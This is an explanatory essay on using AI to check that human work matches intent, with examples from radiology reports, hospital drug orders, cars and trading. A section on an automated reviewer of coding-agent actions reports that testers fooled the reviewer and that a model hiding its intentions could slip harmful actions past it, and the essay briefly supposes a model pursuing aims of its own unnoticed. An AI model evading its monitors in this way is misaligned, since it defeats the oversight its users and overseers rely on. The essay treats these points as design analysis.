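# AI as a checker of human intent rather than a producer of answers

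## What it means for a machine to check what a person meant

An intent check compares what a person did with evidence of what that person meant to do. For example, the person may have written a medical report, changed a computer program or placed an order to sell shares. If the two differ, the machine sends the person a warning, or flag. The check does not assess whether the intention was good.

People did this work before AI systems did. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Philadelphia radiologist Adam Flanders recalls that radiologists often relied on the typists who transcribed their dictation. A good transcriptionist noticed errors and omissions and sent the report back before releasing it. When speech recognition replaced the transcriptionists, the radiologist became the only person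 responsible for checking the text. Large language models can now do part of the transcriptionist's job.

### One report, two sides

Suppose a radiologist sees a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, on the patient's left in a chest X-ray. Her report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression section, which gives the conclusion for the doctor who requested the X-ray. She says "left" in the findings, but the word in the impression is "right".

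This is an ordinary error. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) includes a sample report with the same error, in which a pneumothorax changes sides between the findings and the impression. In *I Am on the Right Side* (2022), the radiologist Phillips admits to getting the side right everywhere else and then reversing it in the impression. He calls his dictation system's software for catching this "nearly worthless".

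A checker is an AI system or program that examines a person's finished or nearly finished work and either raises a flag or does nothing. If a radiology report has "left" in the findings and "right" in the impression, for example, the checker might display the message "The findings have 'left' and the impression has 'right'. Which did you mean?" A program can produce that message without being able to recognize a pneumothorax on an X-ray.

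A producer is an AI system that supplies the work itself. In radiology, some producers write the impression, which *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026) calls the most critical part of the report. Others draft the whole report from the image. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), the radiologist verifies and edits the draft, much as a senior radiologist would edit a trainee's.

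A producer that wrote the impression from the findings would probably have copied "left" correctly, and the radiologist would have had no chance to write "right" instead. But she would be responsible for catching the machine's errors, including sentences that nobody meant. With a checker, she writes the report and the machine checks it. If the checker misses the error, the report is no worse than it would have been without one, provided she took the same care. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) makes a similar point, suggesting that error detection may be the most immediately usable application of language models in radiology because it leaves the radiologist's judgment in place.

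### Where meaning and outcome part

The wrong word could have entered the report at more than one point. The first is when the radiologist put the meaning into words or keystrokes, seeing the left side but saying "right". Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues compared trainees' preliminary reports at a Swiss hospital with the versions senior radiologists signed in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (2020). The words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". The researchers suggest that trainees confuse the sides partly because they must describe the image from the patient's point of view, which reverses the sides on the screen. Fatigue, distraction and time pressure make the confusion worse.

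The mix-up between "one" and "none" probably happened at the next step, from words to record, when the speaker said the correct word and the speech recognition software wrote down a similar one. The reports were in German, where "eine" and "keine" are just as easy to confuse. This explanation is partly an inference, because the comparison tool counted every changed word, including changes that a senior radiologist made after seeing something new in the image.

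In the last step, someone acts on the record. A doctor may read "left" and still put a chest drain into the right side, or may faithfully follow a report that names the wrong side. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) cites wrong-side operations, including the removal of a patient's only functioning kidney. In finance this step can take seconds. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined a Citigroup company in 2024, and its *Final Notice* describes a trader who meant to enter a $58 million basket of shares but entered one worth $444 billion. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader noticed and cancelled the order.

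A checker that has only the text cannot tell whether the radiologist or the software put the word "right" in the impression, but this hardly matters for raising a flag. The checker cannot help when a doctor misreads a correct report, so a hospital worried about that error needs another check at the bedside.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study error distinguish slips from mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, including one in which a person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup and another in which someone threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. He deliberately left out errors in choosing goals and making decisions. These are mistakes, in which the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong.

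The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives medical examples of slips and mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, even if every digit is the one the physician meant to write. Reason also describes lapses, which are failures of memory, such as a nurse giving a dose late. For an intent check, lapses belong with slips because the intention was sound in both cases.

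The radiologist's "right" is a slip. If a technician had instead labeled the image the wrong way round, the radiologist might have written "right" in both the findings and the impression. The report would still be wrong and the patient would be in the same danger, but an intent check would have nothing to flag because she meant every word.

Norman's account of how people notice their own slips explains this limit. Some monitoring process has to compare the intention with the act and find a discrepancy. If the fault lies in the intention, the act matches it and the comparison finds nothing wrong. Norman adds that the comparison must take place at the right level. In his example, a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror said "window" instead, and repeated the request through several rounds of confusion without noticing the error. According to Norman, whatever was monitoring the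 driver's speech was checking whether "window" was pronounced properly, and it was. A spell checker would miss the radiologist's slip for a similar reason, because "right" is spelled correctly. To catch the slip, a program has to compare which side each section assigns to the same pneumothorax.

Even some slips and lapses leave nothing in the text for a checker to compare. Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent kind of error, because a person can lose an intended action while planning it, holding it in memory or carrying it out. If the radiologist describes the pneumothorax in the findings but leaves it out of the impression, a checker can compare the two sections. But a checker that reads only the text can't detect the omission if she sees the pneumothorax and forgets to dictate it.

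A check for unusual actions will also flag some mistakes, because bad decisions are often unusual. The physician with the wrong formula might arrive at a dose far above the normal range. The flag amounts to the question "did you mean this?", and the physician would truthfully answer yes. The question may prompt second thoughts, but it gives the physician no reason to believe that the formula is wrong.

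An intent check therefore differs from a second reader, a person or program that examines the same X-ray for a tumor the first reader missed. A second reader tests whether the report is true. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the text of reports from two Chinese hospitals, and they acknowledge that a model without the image cannot determine whether the radiologist overlooked something. If the findings are "lungs clear" and the impression is "no abnormality", the two agree even if the image shows a tumor.

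The distinction is less sharp for checkers that have the image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a prototype that judged possible left-right errors with 97.4 percent accuracy from text alone and 98.3 percent when it also had the image. If a checker uses the image to settle which side the radiologist's described pneumothorax is on, we still consider that an intent check, because it recovers what she was looking at.

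 Searching the same image for something she never mentioned is second reading.

### What stands in for the intention

A machine has no direct access to what the radiologist meant, so a checker has to work from substitutes. The closest is usually what else the radiologist wrote, in this case the findings. Another is the request that started the task. If the referring doctor wrote "chest pain on the left", an impression of a right-sided pneumothorax is worth questioning. Weng and colleagues used both substitutes, checking X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital for conflicts within each report and for conflicts with the physician's order, such as a fracture of the right tibia on an X-ray of the left knee.

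Each substitute can fail. Phillips describes rereading a dictation and finding that he had repeatedly called the right side "left". Such a report is internally consistent, so only the request or the image would reveal the error. The request can also be wrong. In another of his stories, a doctor phoned to insist that a patient's ear problem was on the right, as recorded in the office note. The scan, the hearing test, the technologist's and nurse's notes, and the patient's own written comment all placed it on the left. A mismatch between two documents is evidence that at least one of them is wrong, but it often doesn't show which.

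The remaining substitute is what is usual for this person or this kind of case. It helps little with the pneumothorax, which could easily be on either side, but much more with the size of a share order. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized the Citigroup firm for having no control that blocked orders based on their size relative to the stock's average daily trading volume. Relying on what is usual can mislead, though, because people sometimes do unusual things on purpose.

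### Three ways to compare

The oldest method is a fixed rule. Weng and colleagues built a dictionary that links each body part in an order to the structures an X-ray of it can show. For example, it links "knee" to femur and tibia, and "chest" to clavicle and ribs. In their example, a doctor orders a chest X-ray and an X-ray of the left shoulder. "Right clavicle fracture" is acceptable in the chest paragraph, because a chest X-ray shows both clavicles, but it is an error under the left shoulder heading. A cruder rule, such as forbidding the word "right" whenever the order contains "left", would flag the phrase in both places. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they fail on phrasing their designers did not foresee, and radiologists at this hospital write their reports in free text.

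A statistical check looks for outliers, such as an order far larger than a trader usually places or a word that is unusual in its context. For *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports, partly by having it predict hidden words from the words around them. The model can then detect an unlikely phrase like "left lung business" and replace "business" with "upper lobe", which sounds similar in Chinese. Confusions of "left" and "right" are harder to detect this way because both words are common in the same places. RadCLARE, which combines the model with a set of rules, caught 27 of 35 such confusions, its lowest rate for any type of error, although 35 is a small sample.

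The newest method gives a language model the documents side by side. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) uses a simple prompt that includes the findings, the conclusion and the question "Is the conclusion consistent with the findings?" The model must answer true or false. A longer version lists errors to look for, including contradictions and the wrong side, site or severity. With this method, nobody has to write a dictionary of body parts, but it is harder to establish why the model gave a particular answer.

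Designers can also combine methods. Weng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o extract the body parts and sides from each report and put them into standard terms, so that "genu varum, Rt" became a statement about the right knee. The fixed rules then decided whether there was an error.

### Silence, soft stops and hard stops

Most of the time, a useful checker does nothing visible. For the times it raises a flag, the designer has to choose how hard the flag is to get past. A soft stop is a warning that the person can dismiss. In health records, the user usually only has to acknowledge it (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018, *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*). A hard stop blocks the action, and that person cannot dismiss it, though some hard stops in hospitals can be lifted after a further step, such as a call to a pharmacist or specialist. A decision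 to go ahead despite a flag is called an override. The Prudential Regulation Authority makes the same distinction for trading, where an individual trader can override a soft block but not a hard one.

A soft stop seems right for the pneumothorax. The radiologist can settle the question in seconds by looking at the image again, and the checker has weak grounds for overruling her. With Phillips's ear patient, a hard stop on any report that conflicted with the referrer's note would have held back the correct report. Hard stops make more sense where legitimate exceptions are very rare and the damage is hard to undo, as with an order of $444 billion.

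Designers also choose when a checker runs. RadCLARE runs after the radiologist submits the report, so it does not interrupt the writing, and shows a pop-up within seconds if it detects an error. Wang and colleagues propose varying the response by type of error, with automatic alerts for explicit errors, such as wrong sides and units, and prompts for the radiologist to review possible omissions or contradictions, which their model identified less reliably.

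### The four outcomes of a check

Any single check ends in one of four ways.

| | The record departs from what the person meant | The record matches what the person meant |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker raises a flag** | Caught error | False alarm |
| **The checker stays silent** | Missed error | Correct silence |

Four measures can be calculated from the table. The base rate is the share of all items that really contain an error, which is the left column's total divided by the total number of items. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 4,431 of 95,582 reports at their main hospital, a base rate of 4.6 percent.

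Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the checker flags. In a test on 1,000 reports, Pan and colleagues counted 506 errors, of which RadCLARE caught 437, for a recall of 86 percent. Specificity is the share of error-free items that the checker does not flag. Wang and colleagues report a specificity of 0.99 for their best model.

Precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flags that point to a real error. RadCLARE caught 437 errors and raised 58 false alarms, so its precision was 437 out of 495, or 88 percent. Precision falls as errors become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same, because there are fewer errors to catch and more error-free cases that can trigger false alarms.

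Before an intent check can be scored, someone has to decide which reports contain errors, and this isn't straightforward. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two senior radiologists labeled the reports from the text alone, without seeing the images or the models' output. When one of them marked a report from the main hospital as faulty, the other did so about 79 percent of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Weng and colleagues counted ambiguous cases as free of error, because confirming them would have required the image. Neither study's labeling involved the people who wrote the reports, so the published figures for recall and precision measure agreement with an expert's reading of what the writer probably meant.

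## Three views on whether AI should check or produce

A hospital that knows a checker's recall and precision still has to decide whether to buy one or spend the same money on a producer that drafts the whole report. People in medicine and other fields tend toward one of three views on this choice. Some want AI to check first and leave the work with the person. Others doubt that checking is safe, because people work differently once a machine checks their work. A third group wants AI to do the work and machines to check most of it, because they think a tired person clicking "approve" protects nobody. These groups overlap. Toyota has worked on both a checker and a producer for cars, and OpenAI has argued for a checker in Kenyan clinics and for machine approval in software.

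### Check first

Miller (2023), a computer scientist, asks the reader of *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you evidence for and against it. If you change your plan, Prudence gives you evidence about the new one, but never an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence that Prudence leads to better decisions. Miller also cites an experiment in which people least liked the designs that best kept them from following wrong advice.

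Miller argues that decision-support software usually works like Bluster, recommending an answer and, in newer versions, explaining it. People then ignore good recommendations because they distrust the machine, or follow bad ones because they trust it too much. Explanations have not reliably fixed either problem, partly because many people pay little attention to them. Miller suspects that once people see an answer, they fixate on it, looking for reasons to accept it and neglecting the alternatives. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best ones jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

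Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, helps with that last step. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, setting aside the unlikely ones, but doesn't choose among the three. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain color and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color). The doctor can then do the same for melanoma, compare the two and decide. Miller calls this "machine-in-the-loop", reversing the usual phrase "human-in-the-loop".

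Miller's claim is narrower than his paper's title, since he recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. He also expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He replies that people will engage more with a tool that follows their own reasoning and lets them control it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the idea. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations, though they were slightly more likely to disregard the machine when it could have helped.

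Other advocates want blunter criticism from AI. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, describes an AI "provocateur" that criticizes your work instead of writing your report, email or code for you. It asks where the argument is thin, what you have assumed and whether the task is worth doing. Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, starts with the example of a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and got a smooth paragraph about the "general consensus". Sarkar argues that it is a mistake to judge such a paragraph as correct or incorrect. Historians learn to ask who constructed an account, from what sources and why, but a reader without that training may simply accept it. He wants the software to supply those questions, or a map of the arguments for and against the claim.

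Sarkar admits that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". He leaves open which provocations to show, how many and how often, and notes that the field has no standard tests for judging such a tool. His essay is a proposal, and much of its support comes from research in schools, which he warns may not apply to offices.

With both tools, as with an intent check, the person commits to something first and the machine then responds to it. But neither is an intent check in the strict sense, because both address more than slips. Miller's could help a doctor who has the wrong diagnosis in mind, and Sarkar's could raise questions about the doctor's goals.

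### Guardian and Chauffeur

The roboticist Gill Pratt, as head of the Toyota Research Institute, drew the same contrast between two systems for cars. Chauffeur replaces the driver, while Guardian leaves the driver in control and steps in when it predicts a crash. In the institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), the transcript of a talk at a technology show in Las Vegas, he explains that both use basically the same software to perceive the road and plan a path. Chauffeur uses it throughout the drive and Guardian only when needed. A company can therefore use the same AI in either role, and choosing to have it check doesn't necessarily mean choosing weaker technology.

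Guardian is a forceful checker that can warn the driver with lights and sounds, and then brake or steer. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019) compares Guardian to the controls of a modern fighter jet, where the pilot moves the stick and a computer translates the pilot's intent into movements that keep the aircraft within safe limits. The driver feels fully in control most of the time, but the system nudges the car back when it nears the edge of what is safe.

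One of Pratt's two reasons for giving Guardian priority concerns what people and machines are good at. In his 2017 talk he described an experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, published in 1948, in which people watched a clock whose hand occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. The longer they watched, the more jumps they missed, even with their eyes on the clock. A driver who supervises a self-driving car has a similar job. If that driver has stopped paying attention and needs 15 seconds to take over, a car going 65 miles per hour must detect trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. Machines' attention doesn't lapse, but they were bad at anticipating other people, such as working out what a policeman means when he waves a driver to stop at a green light. In *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Ackerman quotes Pratt's summary of the problem as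 "who guards whom". Pratt thought it much easier to build a machine that guards a person than one that a person must guard at first but eventually can leave unguarded.

Pratt's other reason was urgency. About 35,000 people had died on American roads the previous year, and he expected highly automated cars to take decades to make up a significant part of the fleet. He argued in 2019 that carmakers had a moral obligation to use the technology in the meantime to save as many lives as possible.

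In *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, the interviewer, Ross, asked how Chauffeur could ever succeed, given that it would have to be better than a human with Guardian. Pratt replied that people in the field had discussed this a lot but had not settled whether the standard should be a person in a basic car or a person in a car with active safety systems. The same issue arises in radiology, where a producer that beats an unaided radiologist may still do worse than a radiologist with a checker.

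### Why the worst case looks like today's

Pratt told Ackerman that there were many ways to give a driver a "blunder prevention device", which does nothing most of the time, then warns the driver and, if necessary, takes control. Such a system doesn't have to be competent at everything. Pratt said, "It needs to only handle the worst cases." That remark contains most of the safety argument for checking.

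1. A person does the work as before and makes errors at today's rate. Call the rate *e*.
2. The checker flags some share of the errors, its recall *r*, and the person corrects them. The error rate falls to *e*(1 − *r*).
3. If the checker fails silently, *r* is zero and the error rate is *e*, the same as today.
4. If the checker fails noisily, it flags work that was fine. The person loses time on each false alarm and occasionally changes something that was right.

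The worst case is therefore today's error rate plus any harm from false alarms. Suppose a department's radiologists make an error in 5 of every 100 reports and a checker catches 4 of the 5. If the checker breaks, 5 faulty reports in 100 go out instead of 1, the same rate as before the department bought it. With a producer, today's error rate is not an upper limit. If the producer makes errors at a rate *p* and the radiologist who reviews its drafts catches a share *h* of them, the error rate in the final reports is *p*(1 − *h*), which may be much lower than 5 in 100 or may be higher.

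The argument depends on step 1's premise that the person works as carefully as before. It also assumes that the person can easily dismiss a flag. A checker can introduce a new kind of harm when a hard stop blocks a correct and urgent drug order, or when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. For Guardian, the "cost of false alarms" could include a collision.

If people grow less careful and their error rate rises from *e* to *e*′, a checker with recall *r* reduces the rate to *e*′(1 − *r*), assuming that it catches the extra errors as often as the old ones. The result is worse than today's only if *e*′ is greater than *e*/(1 − *r*). With a recall of 80 percent, the radiologists could go from 5 slips in 100 reports to 25 before patients were worse off. With a recall of 20 percent, the limit is a little over 6. A good checker thus leaves a lot of room for carelessness while it is working,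 but if it fails silently, all 25 slips reach the record.

Advocates can point to a case in which people seem to have become more careful. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used in a chain of Nairobi clinics. A language model reads the visit record at key points and returns a green mark for no concerns, a yellow one the clinician may ignore, or a red one the clinician must view before continuing. In one example, the clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis and the tool flagged that the blood test also indicated anemia. The tool takes no action itself, and OpenAI calls it a "safety net". Over the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. OpenAI concludes that they learned to avoid common errors before the tool could flag them.

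That would be better than the safety argument requires, since *e* would fall. But Penda also adjusted the tool in the first month, for instance to stop it from reacting to missing blood pressure readings in children, so part of the decline may be due to fewer needless alerts. The alert rate also doesn't show how carefully the clinicians would work when the tool was down.

### People adapt to the machine

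People who hold the second view think that the premise in step 1 is usually false. Their main text, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about plants where a computer controls an industrial process and a human operator stands by. She writes that the designer may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

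Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. Their knowledge of the plant also fades if they don't use it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

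Watching is no easier. Citing Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but she asks who notices when the alarm isn't working. To keep operators attentive, managers sometimes make them write down the readings, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

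Much of this counts against AI that produces answers, and an advocate of checking could fairly cite Bainbridge in support. Dictating her own reports keeps a radiologist in practice in a way that approving drafts may not. Bainbridge also recommends some machine checks on human error. She prefers checking the effects of an action to checking its steps, because checking effects requires no assumption about the operator's method.

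Her argument applies to checkers because of the one task they do take over, looking for errors in finished work. The radiologist rereads her reports because nobody else will notice if she names the wrong side. Once a checker has caught her slips for a few months, rereading turns up very little and other patients are waiting, so she rereads less and more slips reach the checker. Neither she nor the hospital can see this from the signed reports, which are as good as ever. If a software update then disables the checker, more errors get through than before the hospital bought it.

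Bainbridge's question about the alarm is especially hard to answer for a checker that usually shows nothing. A blank screen can mean that the report is fine, the checker missed the error or the checker is switched off. Her advice that control systems should "fail obviously" applies here. A status light would partly meet it by showing whether the checker is running, but it would not reveal an error that a working checker missed.

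Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the adaptation to attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Their review of experiments finds that complacency, meaning reduced care by a person who expects a machine to do the monitoring, occurs when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A related problem, automation bias, can lead people to miss an error because the machine didn't flag it, or to act on a flag that is wrong. The radiologist would do the first if she signed a faulty report because the checker flagged nothing, and the second if she changed a correct "left" to "right" because the checker flagged it. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and teams have it as well as individuals.

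On the attention account, complacency comes from limited attention rather than laziness, so a hospital can't fix it just by telling staff to try harder. A busy person tends to take attention away from whatever a machine already seems to be checking. The review establishes that people adapt to automation, but it covers many kinds, including systems that do the work and aids that recommend answers. How much people adapt to a checker that only flags slips is a separate question, and the formula above shows that the amount is what matters.

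Pratt saw part of this problem himself. He told Ackerman that the worst case might be a car that needs the driver's help once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces the car every 100,000 miles might never see it happen, and would be completely unprepared if it did. The better the machine gets, the more people may over-trust it. Pratt was talking about cars that drive themselves and hand back control, but a skeptic could apply the same argument to Guardian. In his 2019 talk he described a slalom course on which a driver with Guardian never clips a cone, "no matter what input you give". Bainbridge notes that people often correct their own errors within seconds when they can see the results. A driver who never clips a cone loses some of that feedback, and may take corners faster.

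None of this makes a checker worse than no checker. The second view is that using AI as a checker guarantees nothing by itself, so a buyer has to measure how people behave with it, including when it fails. Bainbridge suggests having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

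### Produce the work and let machines check it

Bainbridge also gives a reason to take people out of checking. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. The computer considers more factors, faster than a person can follow. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, she asks, whose decision should stand when the two disagree? She calls the monitor's task impossible. She proposed supporting the operator better, but one could equally conclude that the monitor should be another machine.

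Generative AI has spread this difficulty to offices. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the knowledge worker's job as shifting from producing content to verifying what AI has produced, and notes that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful control. The amount of work to verify is also growing. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) takes up the premise that AI makes plausible work abundant while organizations still rely on occasional reviews and expert gatekeepers, as if such work were scarce. Those methods strain when output grows faster than people's capacity to decide what is correct or worth pursuing.

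OpenAI makes the most concrete case, on grounds of safety as well as speed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) discusses Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands. It must stop and wait for the user's approval before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page. The section "Approval friction harms security" describes three things users do when these requests become annoying.

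- They switch to a mode in which the computer enforces no limits, so the sandbox no longer blocks malicious code or the theft of data.
- They write standing permissions that are far too broad. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program that an agent might write for itself.
- They approve requests without understanding them, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing.

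The productivity argument is simpler. They write that "a personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission to contact Google's website.

OpenAI uses a second agent to review Codex's approval requests in the user's place, so Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often. The researchers argue for keeping the two roles separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may come to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should go ahead. It considers what the user wanted, and will approve a somewhat risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. The reviewer is therefore checking against human intent, but the work it checks was done by a machine rather than a person.

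So this view keeps the checker but changes what it examines and who answers its flags. Toyota had a similar plan for its e-Palette vehicles, which were intended for transport services. Pratt said in 2019 that a service could use any company's Chauffeur with Guardian as a redundant check, which he called "belt-and-suspenders".

Its supporters also hold that most of the value comes from production. Guardian makes a driver safer but does nothing for people who can't drive, and one of the Toyota Research Institute's stated goals was to give them more mobility. A checker in a clinic can't treat patients who have no clinician. Even OpenAI's account of the Nairobi tool describes the safety net as an early form of clinical copilot "rather than the final form", and suggests that a later one might take actions in the health record once a clinician confirms them. A person would still have to approve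 those actions, and the Codex researchers regard human approval as the weak point in their own field.

The case for machine review depends on three premises. First, human approval must add little, at least for routine actions. OpenAI's evidence is that its users loosen their permissions, but its post includes no count of the harm that followed and no test of whether fewer, better requests would have kept people attentive. Second, the machine reviewer must fail on different occasions from the machine it reviews. Two similar models could share a blind spot, in which case the second adds less protection than its test scores suggest. Third, somebody must be able to undo the damage when both fail, because there is no human work to fall back on.

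Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the researchers warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They call the arrangement a compromise and hope that companies will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees.

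### Five questions that divide the views

An intent check is useful only if the AI can make a reasonable guess at what the person meant. OpenAI's reviewer has to make this guess when it decides whether a user really asked for a risky action. Miller's design partly avoids the problem because the doctor tells the tool which diagnosis to test.

Advocates of checking count false alarms as lost time. OpenAI's experience with approval requests suggests that false alarms can do more harm, because annoyed users may switch off the protection altogether and let real errors through as well.

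Those who want AI to check first and those who expect people to adapt disagree mainly about whether people stay careful when an AI checks their work. Settling this requires comparing how much a person's own error rate rises with the share of errors the checker catches.

**Do results improve?** A harmless checker may still not be worth buying. It might catch only errors that somebody would have noticed anyway, or that would never have hurt a patient or lost money. Ross's question to Pratt applies here too, because the alternative to an AI that produces answers is a person using a checker.

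**Does the role remain safe as models grow stronger?** Guardian and Chauffeur ran on basically the same software, so a company with a strong checker may already have most of what it needs for a producer, and a commercial reason to use it as one. A stronger model should also catch more errors, which gives people more reason to rely on it and makes its judgments harder for them to dispute. If the model ever had aims of its own, a person who assumed nothing was wrong whenever it raised no objection would struggle to notice.

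## Clinical records: does the text say what the clinician meant?

How well a checker can guess what a person meant depends on what other evidence the person has left, and clinicians leave a lot. A drug order sits in the same record as the patient's diagnoses, an X-ray report answers a written request, and a consultation note may now come with a recording of what the doctor said. Hospitals were checking what clinicians wrote against other records long before language models, and some of the best evidence on such checks comes from their attempts to stop orders for the wrong patient.

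### Orders for the wrong patient

A doctor with the wrong chart open can write an order that looks normal, so these errors are hard to count. Voluntary reports had suggested that the average hospital had nine a year, according to *Our Impact*, a Columbia University page on the work of the patient safety researcher Jason Adelman and his colleagues.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues used computer records to count orders placed for the wrong patient. They searched for cases in which a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within 10 minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Columbia University gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one in six clinicians had placed at least one.

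An order withdrawn in this way is good evidence of a slip because the clinician's first order shows what they did and their second very probably shows what they meant. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to other errors. The difference between the cancelled order and its replacement indicates whether the error was in the patient, the drug, the dose or the frequency.

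The inference sometimes fails, for example when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same test for the next patient. Adelman's team phoned clinicians soon after each event to ask what had happened, and confirmed 170 of 223 events, or 76 percent, as wrong-patient orders. In the current version of the method, interviewers call within six hours and ask open questions, so that clinicians don't have to begin by admitting an error. Reviewers count doubtful cases as false alarms. Few studies of intent checks have such direct evidence, because few ask the person what they intended.

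The interviews also showed that interruptions accounted for 80.6 percent of the confirmed slips. Clicking on the name next to the intended one, which researchers had thought was the cause, accounted for only 10.6 percent.

Slips are harder to separate from mistakes when the changes are within one patient's orders. In early data from Spector and colleagues, 130 of 151 quick changes of frequency were errors, but that count includes orders placed through lack of knowledge. The size of the change can help. Spector and colleagues regard a correction from 3 to 30 units of insulin as a likely error, whereas a change from 29 to 30 may only reflect the available doses.

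Adelman's team used this way of counting slips to test two checks. They randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of the checks or to neither, over about 900,000 ordering sessions. The milder check displayed the patient's name, sex and age when the clinician opened the order screen, and the clinician clicked once to confirm. The stricter one required the clinician to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened. Clicking to confirm reduced the odds of a withdrawn and re-entered order by 16 percent, and typing the details reduced them by 40 percent.

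Neither system had a record in advance of which patient the clinician meant. The milder check left the comparison to the clinician, who could click without reading. With the stricter check, a clinician who typed the patient's details from memory gave the computer a second statement of intent to compare with the open chart. That may be why the stricter check worked better, although some of the improvement may have come simply from slowing clinicians down.

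The trial counted only errors that clinicians noticed and reversed themselves, which limits what it can show about complacency. If a check made clinicians less likely to look back over their orders, the count would fall even as more errors reached patients. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors that reach the patient, and argue that near misses have the same causes. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether clinicians kept reviewing their orders.

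Hospitals can also remove some causes of wrong-patient errors without adding a check. Many used to register newborns under names like "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one intensive care unit switched to names like "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a near miss fell by 36 percent. In a randomized trial covering 12.1 million orders, clinicians limited to one open chart at a time, as experts had advised, made no fewer of these errors than those who could open four.

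### Drugs that fit no diagnosis

Another early alert compared a drug order with the patient's list of diagnoses. A clinician who orders a diabetes drug for someone with no recorded diabetes may have the wrong chart open or may have picked a drug with a similar name. In such cases, the alert prompted the clinician to enter a diagnosis that would justify the drug.

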